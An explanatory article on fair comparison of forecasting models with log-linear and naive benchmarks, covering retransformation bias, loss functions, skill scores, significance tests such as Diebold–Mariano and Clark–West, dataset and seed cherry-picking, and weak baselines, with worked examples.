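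*The log of gravity revisited*, a reply to the 2006 paper, found that gamma regression had the lowest bias in simulations without zeros. Gamma regression also models the logarithm of the mean but gives large outcomes less weight. The reply recommends choosing the method separately for each dataset. Santos Silva and Tenreyro's own simulations had also favored gamma regression until they rounded the outcomes to whole numbers, which badly biased its estimates.

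Poisson estimates can also fail to exist. If a benchmark has a separate intercept for each shop and one shop never sold the product, the best value for that shop's intercept is minus infinity. Current software can detect and handle such cases.

### Which forecast a loss function favors

Whether a forecaster should apply the correction depends on the loss function. The mean has the lowest expected squared error, and the median has the lowest expected absolute error. When errors are symmetric on the log scale, outcomes are skewed in the original units, so the mean and median differ. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) derives the best forecast for several other losses. The table applies these results to an outcome with a median of 1 and normal log errors.

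| Loss function | Best forecast | s = 0.6 | s = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean, exp(s²/2) | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| Absolute error | Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of the logarithm | Exponential of the mean logarithm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute error as a percentage of the outcome | exp(−s²) | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Percentage error, in the last row, is the measure business forecasters use most, and it can mislead them. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of the outcome, but one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that choosing between models by percentage error systematically selects those whose forecasts are too low, and recommends using the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome instead.

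Gneiting shows the danger of judging forecasts of the mean by absolute error, using three imaginary forecasters of a volatile asset value. A statistician knows the process that generates the data and forecasts the true mean each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had by far the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician could have reduced that error to 0.86 by forecasting the median, which can be calculated from the same known process.

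Gneiting advises telling forecasters the loss function in advance, or telling them which feature of the distribution to report and scoring them with a loss that suits it. The choice of feature should depend on how the forecast will be used. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) uses squared error because its predictions are summed, and the mean of a total equals the sum of the means, which is generally not true of medians. If 100 shops each have median sales of 100 units and log errors of standard deviation 1, the medians sum to 10,000 but expected total sales are about 16,500.

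### An 8% advantage from nothing

A mismatch between the benchmark's forecast and the loss can make a complex model look skillful when its inputs have no predictive value. For example, an outcome with a median of 1 and normal log errors of standard deviation 1 has a mean of 1.649 and a variance of 4.67. A constant forecast f then has an expected squared error of 4.67 + (f − 1.649)². The log-linear benchmark, exponentiated without a correction, forecasts 1, so its expected squared error is 4.67 + 0.42 = 5.09. A neural network with no useful inputs, trained to minimize squared error in the original units, would learn to forecast 1.649 and have an expected squared error of 4.67.

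The network's error is 8% lower, although the two models use the same information. Multiplying the benchmark's forecasts by 1.649 removes the whole difference, which is at least as large as many published improvements. When log errors are normal with constant spread, 8% is also about the largest difference that a missing correction can produce in squared error, because at larger spreads the unavoidable scatter of outcomes grows faster than the bias.

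The correction worsens the benchmark's score under absolute error by 12%, from 1.126 to 1.263. A researcher who routinely corrects the benchmark and then reports mean absolute error handicaps it, and a rival that forecasts the median will appear to have an advantage.

The same bias affects machine-learning models trained on logarithms. In *TranSUN*, a paper from Alibaba, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on log(1 + y) for eight artificial distributions. After conversion to the original units, its predictions were between 2% and 53% below the true mean. They added a second output that learns the ratio of the outcome to the first output's prediction during training, which reduced the error to less than 1% in every case. Comparing an uncorrected model with a corrected regression would unfairly favor the regression.

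Corrections can also change which of two complex models ranks higher. *Fair Property Tax* (2026), a study of machine-learning methods for valuing property, normally converts predicted log prices to dollars by exponentiating them without a correction. When it applied a smearing factor as a check, two of its methods swapped ranks on both R² and mean absolute error because the factor was larger for one than for the other.

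### A retail promotion planner

Cooper, Baron and colleagues (1999), in *PromoCast™*, describe a commercial planner that forecasts how many units of a product each supermarket will sell during a promotion. The planner is a regression of the logarithm of units sold on 67 variables, including the discount, the type of advertisement and display, and averages from past promotions. It adds half the mean squared error to the predicted logarithm before exponentiating. Cooper and colleagues fitted eight versions, for fast and slow sellers and for promotions of one to four weeks.

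They compared it with the product's average sales in past promotions with similar advertising and display. They counted how often each forecast was within one or two cases of the right order, because shops order by the case, typically 12 units.

| Validation study | Promotions | Planner, within 1 case | Past average, within 1 case | Planner, within 2 cases | Past average, within 2 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
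| First | 20,710 | 69% | 39% | 83% | 62% |
| Second | 30,569 | 66% | 63% | 80% | 75% |

The first study used the displays that auditors found in the shops, which a retailer would not know in advance. In the second, on 212 fast-selling items, Cooper and colleagues had to guess the type of display, and the planner's advantage almost disappeared. The second result better indicates what the 67 variables add when a retailer plans without knowing what each store manager will do.

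Neither study tested the correction itself, and the share of forecasts within one case of actual sales is a poor test of it. Suppose sales have a median of 36 units and log errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. A forecast of the median falls within 12 units of actual sales 43% of the time, while a forecast of the mean, 43 units, does so 36% of the time. The planner may therefore have scored lower because of a correction that is right for estimating total sales. Past averages also estimate the mean, so comparing the planner with them is reasonably fair on this point.

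Neither the mean nor the median is ideal for deciding how much to order. Cooper and colleagues note that running out costs a shop more than overstocking. If each missing unit costs four times as much as each unsold one, the best order is the 80th percentile of sales, about 60 units in this example. A log-linear regression with normal errors gives this percentile as exp(μ + 0.84s).

### Scoring on the log scale

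Another option is to leave the forecasts as logarithms and score them on that scale. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose this for epidemics, as a supplement to scores in the original units. Their main argument is that infections grow exponentially, so a good model gets the growth rate right. Suppose 1,000 weekly cases grow at a continuous rate of 0.3 a week, reaching 3,320 after four weeks. A model that assumes a rate of 0.5 would forecast 7,389 cases, an error of 4,069, and a model that assumes 0.1 would forecast 1,492, an error of 1,828. Both rates are off by 0.2, but the model that underestimates growth has less than half the absolute error. On the log scale, both models have an absolute error of 0.8.

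One study rescored forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths by seven models in 32 European locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022. The forecasts were probability distributions, scored with an extension of absolute error. In the original units, large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the results, and models received the largest penalties for forecasting further growth after a peak had passed. On the log scale, they were penalized more for missing the start of a new wave. The rankings changed noticeably, although a combination of many teams' forecasts came first on both scales.

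The baseline for case forecasts was one of the models whose scores changed most. Its distributions often included zero, which is extremely far from any positive number in relative terms, so its relative score worsened on the log scale. Other models' advantages over it therefore depended partly on the scale used for scoring. Bosse and colleagues had added 1 to every number before taking logarithms and suggest that adding 10 might have reduced this problem. The constant also determines how much weight each location receives. When they added only 0.001, the smallest locations received the most.

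There is a reasonable case against the log scale. Johannes Bracher, one of the coauthors, had argued in earlier work with others that large outbreaks should count for more because they matter more to public health. A 50% error matters more to a hospital planning beds when it means 5,000 patients than when it means five. The log scale suits users who care about growth rates, early warnings or percentage errors across places of very different size.

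Scoring forecasts on the log scale removes the need for retransformation, but it can give the log-linear benchmark a false advantage instead. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, the benchmark's mean squared error on the log scale is 1.00. The network that learned to forecast the mean, 1.649, has an error of 1.25 because the logarithm of its forecast is 0.5 too high. It appears 25% worse than the regression, although both use the same information. Dividing the network's forecasts by 1.649 before scoring would make the two errors equal.

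## Measuring and testing an advantage over the benchmark

Once a model and its benchmark forecast the same feature of the outcome, a researcher can compare their errors on the same test data. The size of the difference is separate from its reliability, since a large advantage over only twenty forecasts may be luck, while one measured over a million may be real but too small to be useful.

### Relative errors and skill scores

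The simplest comparison divides the model's mean absolute error (MAE) by the benchmark's:

relative MAE = MAE of the model / MAE of the benchmark

A value below 1 means that the model was more accurate. The skill score expresses the same comparison as a proportional reduction, and it works with any loss for which a perfect forecast scores zero:

skill score = 1 − (loss of the model / loss of the benchmark)

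It is 0 when the two losses are equal and 1, or 100%, for a perfect model. It has no lower limit. Theil's U, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, is the ratio of root mean square errors when the benchmark is persistence:

U = RMSE of the model / RMSE of persistence

In Meese and Rogoff's results for the dollar/mark rate twelve months ahead, the best regression had a U of 15.25/12.98, or 1.17. Theil also used the name U for a different statistic that runs from 0 to 1 and involves no benchmark, so a reported U needs a definition.

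Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which takes its denominator from the training data:

MASE = MAE of the model on test data / average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| in the training data

This measure was proposed as an alternative to those that divide each error by the benchmark's error on the same date. If persistence is almost exactly right one month, that month's ratio is enormous, and if two successive values are equal, the ratio is undefined. The average absolute change over the whole training period is zero only if the series never changes. For seasonal data, the denominator usually compares each value with the same season a year earlier.

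The yearly sales from the earlier worked example show how the measures differ. A forecaster given the values 100, 130, 160 and 220 had to forecast the next one, which was 270. The average yearly change in the training data was 40.

| Forecast | Error | Relative MAE | Skill score | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear regression | 8.3 | 0.17 | 83% | 0.21 |
| Straight line | 20 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.50 |
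| Persistence | 50 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.25 |

Persistence has a MASE of 1.25 here because sales rose faster in the test year than before. A model can therefore have a MASE above 1 and still beat persistence. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) warns that the gap between persistence's MASE and 1 widens with the horizon, because the usual denominator measures errors one step ahead. On a random walk, persistence's typical error twelve steps ahead is √12, or about 3.5, times its error one step ahead. A model with a MASE of 2 at that horizon would have a skill score of 42% against persistence. Reporting the benchmark's MASE on the same test data shows whether a model beats it.

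### The same model against two benchmarks

A skill score depends on both the model and the benchmark. If a neural network has an average error of 15 and the benchmark has an average error of 20, the network's skill is 1 − 15/20, or 25%. If tuning then lowers the benchmark's error to 16, the network's skill falls to 1 − 15/16, or 6%, although its forecasts haven't changed. The score also depends on the choice of loss. If these errors are root mean square errors, the network's skill in mean squared error is 44% against the original benchmark and 12% against the tuned one.

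Readers can calculate a network's skill against the regression even when a paper reports only each model's skill against persistence. If the network's skill against persistence is 25% and the regression's is 20%, the network's skill against the regression is 1 − 0.75/0.80, or about 6%.

A skill score also measures progress toward a perfect forecast, which is usually impossible. If noise kept every forecaster's error above 12, the network would have removed 5 of the 8 removable points of the original benchmark's error, but only 1 of the 4 removable points of the tuned benchmark's error. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) makes this criticism of skill scores for probability forecasts, and adds that in practice nobody knows the best attainable score.

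Wheatcroft also shows that skill scores are biased in small samples. If two forecasters are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the expected skill score of one against the other, measured by mean squared error, is 1 − N/(N − 2), where N is the number of forecasts. That is −11% for 20 forecasts and −2% for 100. The bias arises because the score uses the ratio of the model's error to the benchmark's, and a lucky run for the benchmark can double that ratio, while an equally unlucky run only halves it. A researcher who averages skill scores over many short series will therefore understate the model's skill.

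### Averaging over many series

Most studies test a model on many series and report one overall figure. If the raw errors are added up, the series with the largest values dominate the total. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, judged root mean square error unreliable for comparing accuracy across series. Averaging the ratios of model error to benchmark error gives every series equal weight, and can reverse the ranking of the models. The table below compares two invented networks on national sales and on two shops.

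| | Benchmark's error | Network A's error | Network B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sales | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| First shop | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Second shop | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Skill, from summed errors | 0% | 9% | −4% |
| Skill, from averaged ratios | 0% | −9% | 28% |

Network A suits someone planning national production, and network B suits someone stocking shops. A single headline figure would hide the choice between them.

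Each averaged ratio in the table is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n ratios. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, explain why the ordinary average is unsuitable. If a model halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ordinary average of the ratios ½ and 2 is 1.25, so the benchmark looks better. If the benchmark's errors are divided by the model's instead, the average is still 1.25, but now the model looks better. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. They also show that averaging MASE over series can amount to taking an ordinary average of relative errors, so it can also make the benchmark look better than it is.

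Recent test suites have adopted the geometric mean. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 100 forecasting tasks, defines the skill score as one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios, with the seasonal naive forecast as the benchmark. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same formula, but its benchmark is a forecast that repeats the last value. *DPAL* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, also uses geometric means.

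In a geometric mean, one nearly perfect result can outweigh many poor ones. With 100 tasks, a ratio of 0.0001 on one of them gives a model 8.8% skill even if it equals the benchmark on the other 99. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, which reduces the skill in this example to 4.5%. They also report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model has the lower error, but this doesn't reflect the size of each win or loss. A model whose error is 1% smaller than the benchmark's on 60 tasks and 20% larger on the other 40 has a win rate of 60% and a skill score of −7%.

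Weights chosen for business reasons can make rankings of forecasters unreliable. The M5 retail contest gave total sales across all shops and products as much weight as all 30,490 individual product series combined. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) found that rankings became much less stable as the weight on total sales increased. Measures that ignored scale gave almost perfectly stable rankings, but the totals that managers care about had almost no influence on them.

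### The Diebold–Mariano test

Whichever measure a researcher chooses, the result comes from a limited test period and might differ in another. The usual check is a four-step test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

1. For each date t, subtract the model's loss from the benchmark's loss. The difference dₜ is positive when the model did better.
2. Average the n differences to get d̄.
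3. Estimate how much d̄ would vary by chance. For forecasts h periods ahead, the estimated variance of d̄ is (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/n. Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is their autocovariance at lag k, which measures how far differences k periods apart move together.
4. Divide d̄ by the square root of that variance:

DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/n]

If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average and the sample is large, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would then occur about 5% of the time. Both models tend to do badly on the same dates, and taking the difference on each date removes much of this shared variation.

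If the mean difference is 0.5, the standard deviation of the differences is 4 and there are 100 independent forecasts, the statistic is 0.5/(4/√100), or 1.25. Chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about 21% of the time. With 1,764 forecasts, the same mean and standard deviation give 0.5/(4/√1,764), or 5.25, which is very hard to attribute to luck. The statistic reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, at about 246 forecasts.

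A value of 1.25 does not show that the models are equally good. If the true advantage were exactly 0.5, a test on 100 forecasts would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and detecting it four times out of five would take about 500 forecasts. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares combinations of two kinds of neural network with persistence on 966 days of the S&P 500 stock index. Persistence had the lower squared error in both comparisons, by 1.35 and 1.15 standard errors. Neither difference was significant, and the paper concludes that the test period was too short to separate the models, rather than that they were equally accurate.

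The autocovariances matter because forecasts made at successive dates overlap. Twelve-month-ahead forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of surprises, so they are not independent evidence. If neighboring differences have a correlation of 0.4 and more distant ones have none, as can happen with forecasts two steps ahead, the variance of the mean is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 times what it would be if the differences were uncorrelated, so the statistic for 100 forecasts falls from 1.25 to 0.93.

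Small samples need a further correction. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, multiplies the statistic by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n] and compares the result with Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution. For n = 100 forecasts made h = 12 months ahead, this multiplies the statistic by 0.88. The study's benchmark was whichever of two traditional models had the lower error at each horizon. This makes the benchmark hard for the complex models to beat, although choosing it by its test error also gives it a small unfair advantage.

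The corrected test can still fail for forecasts several steps ahead. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is then frequently negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. Their remedies include variance estimators that cannot be negative. Strong autocorrelation in the loss differences is a more serious problem. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that it makes a real advantage over the benchmark harder to detect. Beyond a certain threshold, the test has no power to detect an advantage and also wrongly rejects equal accuracy. Long runs on one side of zero in a plot of the differences over time are a warning of this problem.

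### When the complex model contains the benchmark

The Diebold–Mariano test can be misleading when the benchmark is nested in the complex model, meaning that setting some of the complex model's coefficients to zero gives the benchmark. For example, a log-linear regression on last month's sales is nested in a regression that adds ten economic indicators, and a volatility regression such as HAR is nested in any model that adds inputs to it.

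If the ten indicators are useless, the errors in their estimated coefficients only add noise to the larger model's forecasts, so the benchmark should have the lower error in the test data. Write e₁ for the benchmark's error, e₂ for the larger model's error, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for their forecasts. Since e₂ = e₁ − (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁),

e₂² = e₁² − 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁) + (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)²

If the extra inputs carry no information, they cannot predict the benchmark's errors, and the middle term averages about zero. The last term is never negative. The larger model's mean squared error therefore exceeds the benchmark's by about the average of (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)².

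Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove this penalty before testing. For each date they compute

fₜ = e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

They then divide the average of fₜ by its standard error. In a one-sided test, a result above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level and one above 1.282 at the 10% level. For forecasts more than one step ahead, the standard error has to allow for autocorrelation.

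In 48 sets of simulations, the extra inputs were useless, so a 10% test should have wrongly rejected the benchmark about 10% of the time. The median rate was 8% with the adjustment and 0.8% without it. A test that rejects so rarely also misses real effects. In a simulation resembling stock returns, an extra input reduced the true squared error by about 5%. With 360 forecasts, the adjusted test detected this improvement 19% of the time and the unadjusted test 3% of the time.

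Their example from real data shows why the result needs careful wording. They forecast U.S. economic growth for 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004. The benchmark was a regression on the previous quarter's growth, and the larger model added four past values of an index of economic activity. When they fitted both models to a moving window of recent data, the larger model had a slightly higher mean squared error (3.93 against 3.89), but the adjusted statistic was 2.07, so they rejected the benchmark.

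The two results are compatible because the Clark–West test assesses whether the extra inputs contain useful information, while the raw errors show whether the fitted model used that information well enough to forecast better. The Clark–West statistic of 2.07 would matter to an economist studying what drives growth, but someone forecasting the next quarter would have done slightly better with the benchmark. A significant Clark–West statistic therefore does not show that a model is more accurate, and readers also need the unadjusted errors.

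The theory behind the test covers linear models fitted by least squares, and Clark and West note that some of it may not extend to nonlinear models. It is at best a rough guide for a neural network that adds a learned correction to a log-linear regression. Two models that share some inputs may give identical forecasts even if neither model contains the other. The loss differences and their variance then both shrink to zero, and the usual statistic no longer works. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, handle such cases by adding a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

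### Many rivals at once

Testing many models separately against one benchmark produces false discoveries. If 20 models are no better than the benchmark and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly different at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, compares the whole group with the benchmark while controlling the overall error rate (Corradi and Swanson, 2011, *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions*).

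*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) presents a method that needs no benchmark. The researcher first tests whether all the models have the same expected loss. If the test rejects equality, the researcher removes the worst performer and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. In large samples, the remaining set contains the best model with at least the chosen probability, such as 90%. Stopping at the first non-rejection keeps errors from accumulating across the repeated tests.

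The size of the set depends on how well the data can distinguish the candidates. If a log-linear regression and five neural networks all remain, the data have not shown that any network is better than the regression. If the regression drops out, there is evidence that at least one other candidate is better. Either result applies only to the candidates included, so a network may remain only because the strongest simple method was not among them.

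Hansen and colleagues used the method to resolve a disagreement about inflation forecasts. In 1999, James Stock and Mark Watson had found that a "no change" forecast was worse than regressions using measures of economic activity. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that such regressions had difficulty beating "no change". The two pairs had defined "no change" differently. Stock and Watson's forecast repeated the previous month's inflation rate, and it was excluded from the confidence set in both test periods. Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast repeated the rate over the past year, which smooths out monthly noise, and it had the lowest squared error of any forecast in the later period.

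A model that leads early in a study may fall behind later. Rerunning an ordinary test every month and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false winners. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the model confidence set method so that a researcher can update the set as new outcomes arrive.

### Choosing datasets and random seeds

These corrections work only if the researcher counts every comparison, and papers rarely count the choice of datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much freedom that choice allows. They ranked seven classical and six deep-learning forecasting methods by a percentage error on widely used datasets, then looked for the small groups of datasets that would make each method look best.

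By picking four favorable datasets, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Papers introducing such models typically use three to six datasets. Roque and colleagues found that using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%. TCN, a convolutional network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a researcher could have picked six datasets on which it came out best. Exponential smoothing tied with the neural network NHITS for the best median rank, and its rank varied less.

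Roque and colleagues also count accidental selection as cherry-picking, such as using a small set of datasets that happens to suit a model. If a model is no better than the benchmark and has an even chance of winning on each of thirteen datasets, it has a 95% chance of winning on at least four. A paper that reports only four wins looks convincing, and a Diebold–Mariano test on each of the four cannot correct for the nine omitted datasets. Even without selection, four wins out of four are weak evidence, because a model only as good as the benchmark would win all four one time in sixteen.

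The best protection against a biased choice of datasets is to fix the list before seeing any results, or to use every dataset in an established suite. Shchur and colleagues also estimate how much a result depends on the mix of tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random from their 100, with repeats allowed, recompute the skill score between two models, and do this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form a confidence interval. The procedure is paired, meaning that both models are always scored on the same tasks. The interval is too narrow if many tasks are near copies of one another, so the suite avoids using one dataset at several horizons. The interval also cannot correct for a biased choice of the original 100 tasks.

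A neural network can also beat the benchmark because of a lucky random seed. The seed sets the random starting weights and often the order in which the network processes the training data, so retraining with a new seed gives different forecasts. Suppose five training runs of a network have errors of 14.2, 15.1, 15.6, 15.8 and 16.3, and the benchmark's error is 15. The best run has a skill score of 5%, but the average run has a skill score of −3%, so reporting only the best run would make the network look better than the benchmark when it is slightly worse on average. If errors are normally distributed across seeds, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 better.

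A researcher can fairly report the mean and spread over all seeds, choose one seed using data from before the test period, or average the forecasts from all the runs. Under squared or absolute error, the averaged forecast never does worse than the runs do on average. A Diebold–Mariano test on a single run does not account for variation between seeds, because it treats that run's forecasts as given. In the example, the network's mean error over the five seeds is 0.4 above the benchmark's, with a standard error of about 0.36, so five seeds are also too few to conclude that the network is worse.

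### An advantage large enough to matter

A significant result shows that an advantage is probably not zero, but the advantage may still be very small. The statistic of 5.25 came from a mean difference of 0.5 over 1,764 forecasts. With that same statistic, the skill score would be 25% if the benchmark's average loss were 2, and 0.5% if the average loss were 100. With a million independent forecasts and the same standard deviation, a difference of 0.01 would give a significant statistic of 2.5.

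A confidence interval is more useful for a decision because it has the same units as the loss. The interval is −0.28 to 1.28 for 100 forecasts and 0.31 to 0.69 for 1,764. If the loss is the number of items by which a shop's forecast misses, and each item costs $2, the longer test implies a saving of $0.63 to $1.37 per forecast. At the midpoint of $1, a business that makes 1,764 forecasts a year would save about $1,800, which is unlikely to pay for building and maintaining a neural network. A chain that makes ten million forecasts a year would save about $10 million.

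Those sums assume that the cost rises in proportion to the error, which is often untrue. A shop that orders in cases of 12 will usually place the same order when its forecast changes by half a unit. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* points out that a business may tolerate large errors where they cost little, for example in extra inventory. A researcher who knows how a business turns forecasts into orders can calculate the orders that each model would have led to and compare their total costs.

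The timing of errors can matter as much as their average size. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) points out that the Diebold–Mariano test concerns only the average gain, and that long spells of poor forecasts, which the test treats as noise, can be harmful in themselves. A model that does slightly better than the regression in most years but much worse throughout a recession can have a lower average error and still be the wrong choice for a central bank.

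## Weak and poorly tuned baselines

The usual measures and tests cannot detect a badly fitted benchmark. A network may beat a regression by a wide and statistically significant margin only because the regression was poorly fitted. A baseline is weak if a competent user of the same simple method would have beaten it with the same data, so a large error alone does not make it weak. In Meese and Rogoff's study, persistence forecasts of the yen a year ahead were off by 18%, but persistence has no settings to tune, so nobody could have applied it better. A regression with a much smaller error can be weak if an hour's work would have reduced that error further.

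### Penalties, curves and interactions

A regression with many inputs usually needs regularization, a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose an analyst fits ordinary least squares with k useless inputs to n observations. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error on new data is roughly

σ² × (1 + k/(n − k − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 100 inputs and 200 observations, that is about twice σ². A network that ignored every input and always forecast the average would have an error of about σ², so its skill score against this regression would be about 50%. A ridge regression with a strong penalty would also forecast close to the average, and the network's apparent skill would disappear.

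*SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a test suite of recordings from mouse brains, includes an extreme case of a poorly tuned baseline. It forecasts how often each of 27,212 neurons will fire in the next 50 milliseconds from the previous half-second of activity. The main score is the correlation between forecast and actual firing, with more weight on neurons whose activity varies more. One baseline was a linear model with about 7,000 inputs per neuron and a tiny fixed penalty. Its correlation was 1.000 on the training data, but it scored −0.015 on later data. Seven neural networks scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

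Minnick and colleagues then retuned the linear model by choosing the best of four much larger penalties for each of the 39 recording sessions. Its score rose to only 0.023, so the poor choice of penalty explained less than a tenth of the gap. The largest of the four penalties was best in 32 sessions, which suggests that an even larger one might have helped a little. But they chose the penalties on the same data they used for scoring, which favors the linear model.

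The paper describes the tuned linear model as about 20 times worse than the networks, but that figure depends on how the scores are weighted. In a plain average over neurons, the linear model scored 0.027 and the networks scored 0.082 to 0.167, or three to six times as much. The networks were also trained on all the sessions together, while each linear model was fitted to only one. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by a badly tuned baseline.

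Another common fault is to include only a linear term for each input. Electricity demand, for example, rises in both cold and hot weather. Suppose demand is 120, 105, 100, 105 and 120 on days with temperatures of 8, 13, 18, 23 and 28°C. A regression with temperature as its only input finds a slope of zero and forecasts about 110 every day, with or without a logarithm. If the analyst adds the square of the temperature, the regression on raw demand fits all five days exactly. A network that learns the curve would easily beat the first regression but not the second. Leaving out interactions between inputs can weaken a baseline in the same way.

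Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Baseline Models*, tested how much such repairs matter in medicine. They chose five recent, well-cited prediction studies with accessible data as typical examples of the field. For four of these, they fitted their own baselines, mainly logistic regressions, since the outcomes were yes or no. Depending on the dataset, they added squared terms or gave rare outcomes more weight. They compared the models partly by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

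Fixing the baselines mattered most for predicting deaths among about 29,000 people with COVID-19. The published neural network had an AUC of about 0.70, and the original study's baselines did not adjust for the rarity of deaths (1.8% of cases). A logistic regression that gave deaths more weight had an AUC of about 0.83. For deaths after stomach cancer surgery, a regression had an AUC of 0.75, against 0.77 for a combination of models that automated software had selected. A regression also nearly matched gradient-boosted decision trees at predicting positive COVID-19 tests, a task for which the original study had no baseline. All seven inputs for that task were yes-or-no variables, which squaring leaves unchanged, so any gain from the quadratic terms must have come from products of two different inputs.

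The heart disease example had only 303 patients. Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt the published transformer, a type of neural network. It classified 90% of the test patients correctly, compared with 87% for logistic regression. The test set was a tenth of the data, so the difference is about one patient. On patients from other hospitals, the regression classified 74% correctly and the transformer 70%, although the regression gave more false alarms.

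These results show that a good regression can match or beat published models, but five hand-picked studies cannot show how often that happens. The rebuilt models were also not exact copies of the originals. The fifth study was a contest to predict sepsis. When tested at a new hospital, its five leading entries did more harm than good by the organizers' measure of clinical usefulness. Wolfrath and colleagues think stronger baselines would have helped there, but they could not test the idea because they had no access to that hospital's data.

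### Missing and mismatched comparisons

A comparison needs a trivial reference as well as a well-fitted regression. In the study of surgical deaths, the combined model was right about 84% of the time and the regression 81%. Only 8.8% of the patients died, so a forecast that everyone would survive would have been right about 91% of the time. That forecast is useless to a surgeon, but including it would have shown that accuracy was the wrong measure.

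*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) shows the same problem in forecasts of the S&P 500 stock index. It trained 720 neural networks, 30 in each of 24 configurations, to forecast the next day's close, and fitted five linear regressions to the same inputs, which included the latest close, interest rates and measures of market momentum.

| Forecast | Root mean square error, index points |
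|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 |
| Best network configuration, average of 30 runs | 53.97 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 |
| Worst linear regression | 55.19 |

No configuration had a lower average error than persistence, which uses today's price as the forecast. If the study had compared the networks only with the regressions, it could truthfully have reported that the best configuration was 1.2% more accurate than the best regression, even though both were less accurate than persistence.

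The paper attributes the much larger gains claimed in earlier studies to three errors. One is leaving out the persistence forecast. Another is reporting only the best of many training runs, which the paper estimates can lower the reported error by 1 to 3 points. The best of its own 180 single-layer recurrent networks had an error of 52.99, so a researcher who reported only that run could have claimed to beat persistence.

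The third error, which matters more, is that some researchers smooth the price series and then score the model against the smoothed prices. This removes many of the daily fluctuations that make prices hard to forecast, and can lower the reported error by 10 to 20 points. Combined with picking the best run, it can turn a true error of about 55 points into a reported 34. That looks 36% better than persistence scored on actual prices, but persistence would also improve if it were scored on the smoothed series. The paper describes these errors as frequent but does not count how many studies make them.

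Preprocessing can also favor one model in less obvious ways, such as when only one of the two gets a correction for retransformation bias. Giving the models different inputs can have the same effect. Xing and Kaheh (2026), in *Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, found that removing weather data raised errors in electricity demand forecasts by 5% to 7%, and removing recent demand raised them by more than 15%. A regression without these inputs could lose by similar margins to a network that has them, even if the network's more complex form added nothing.

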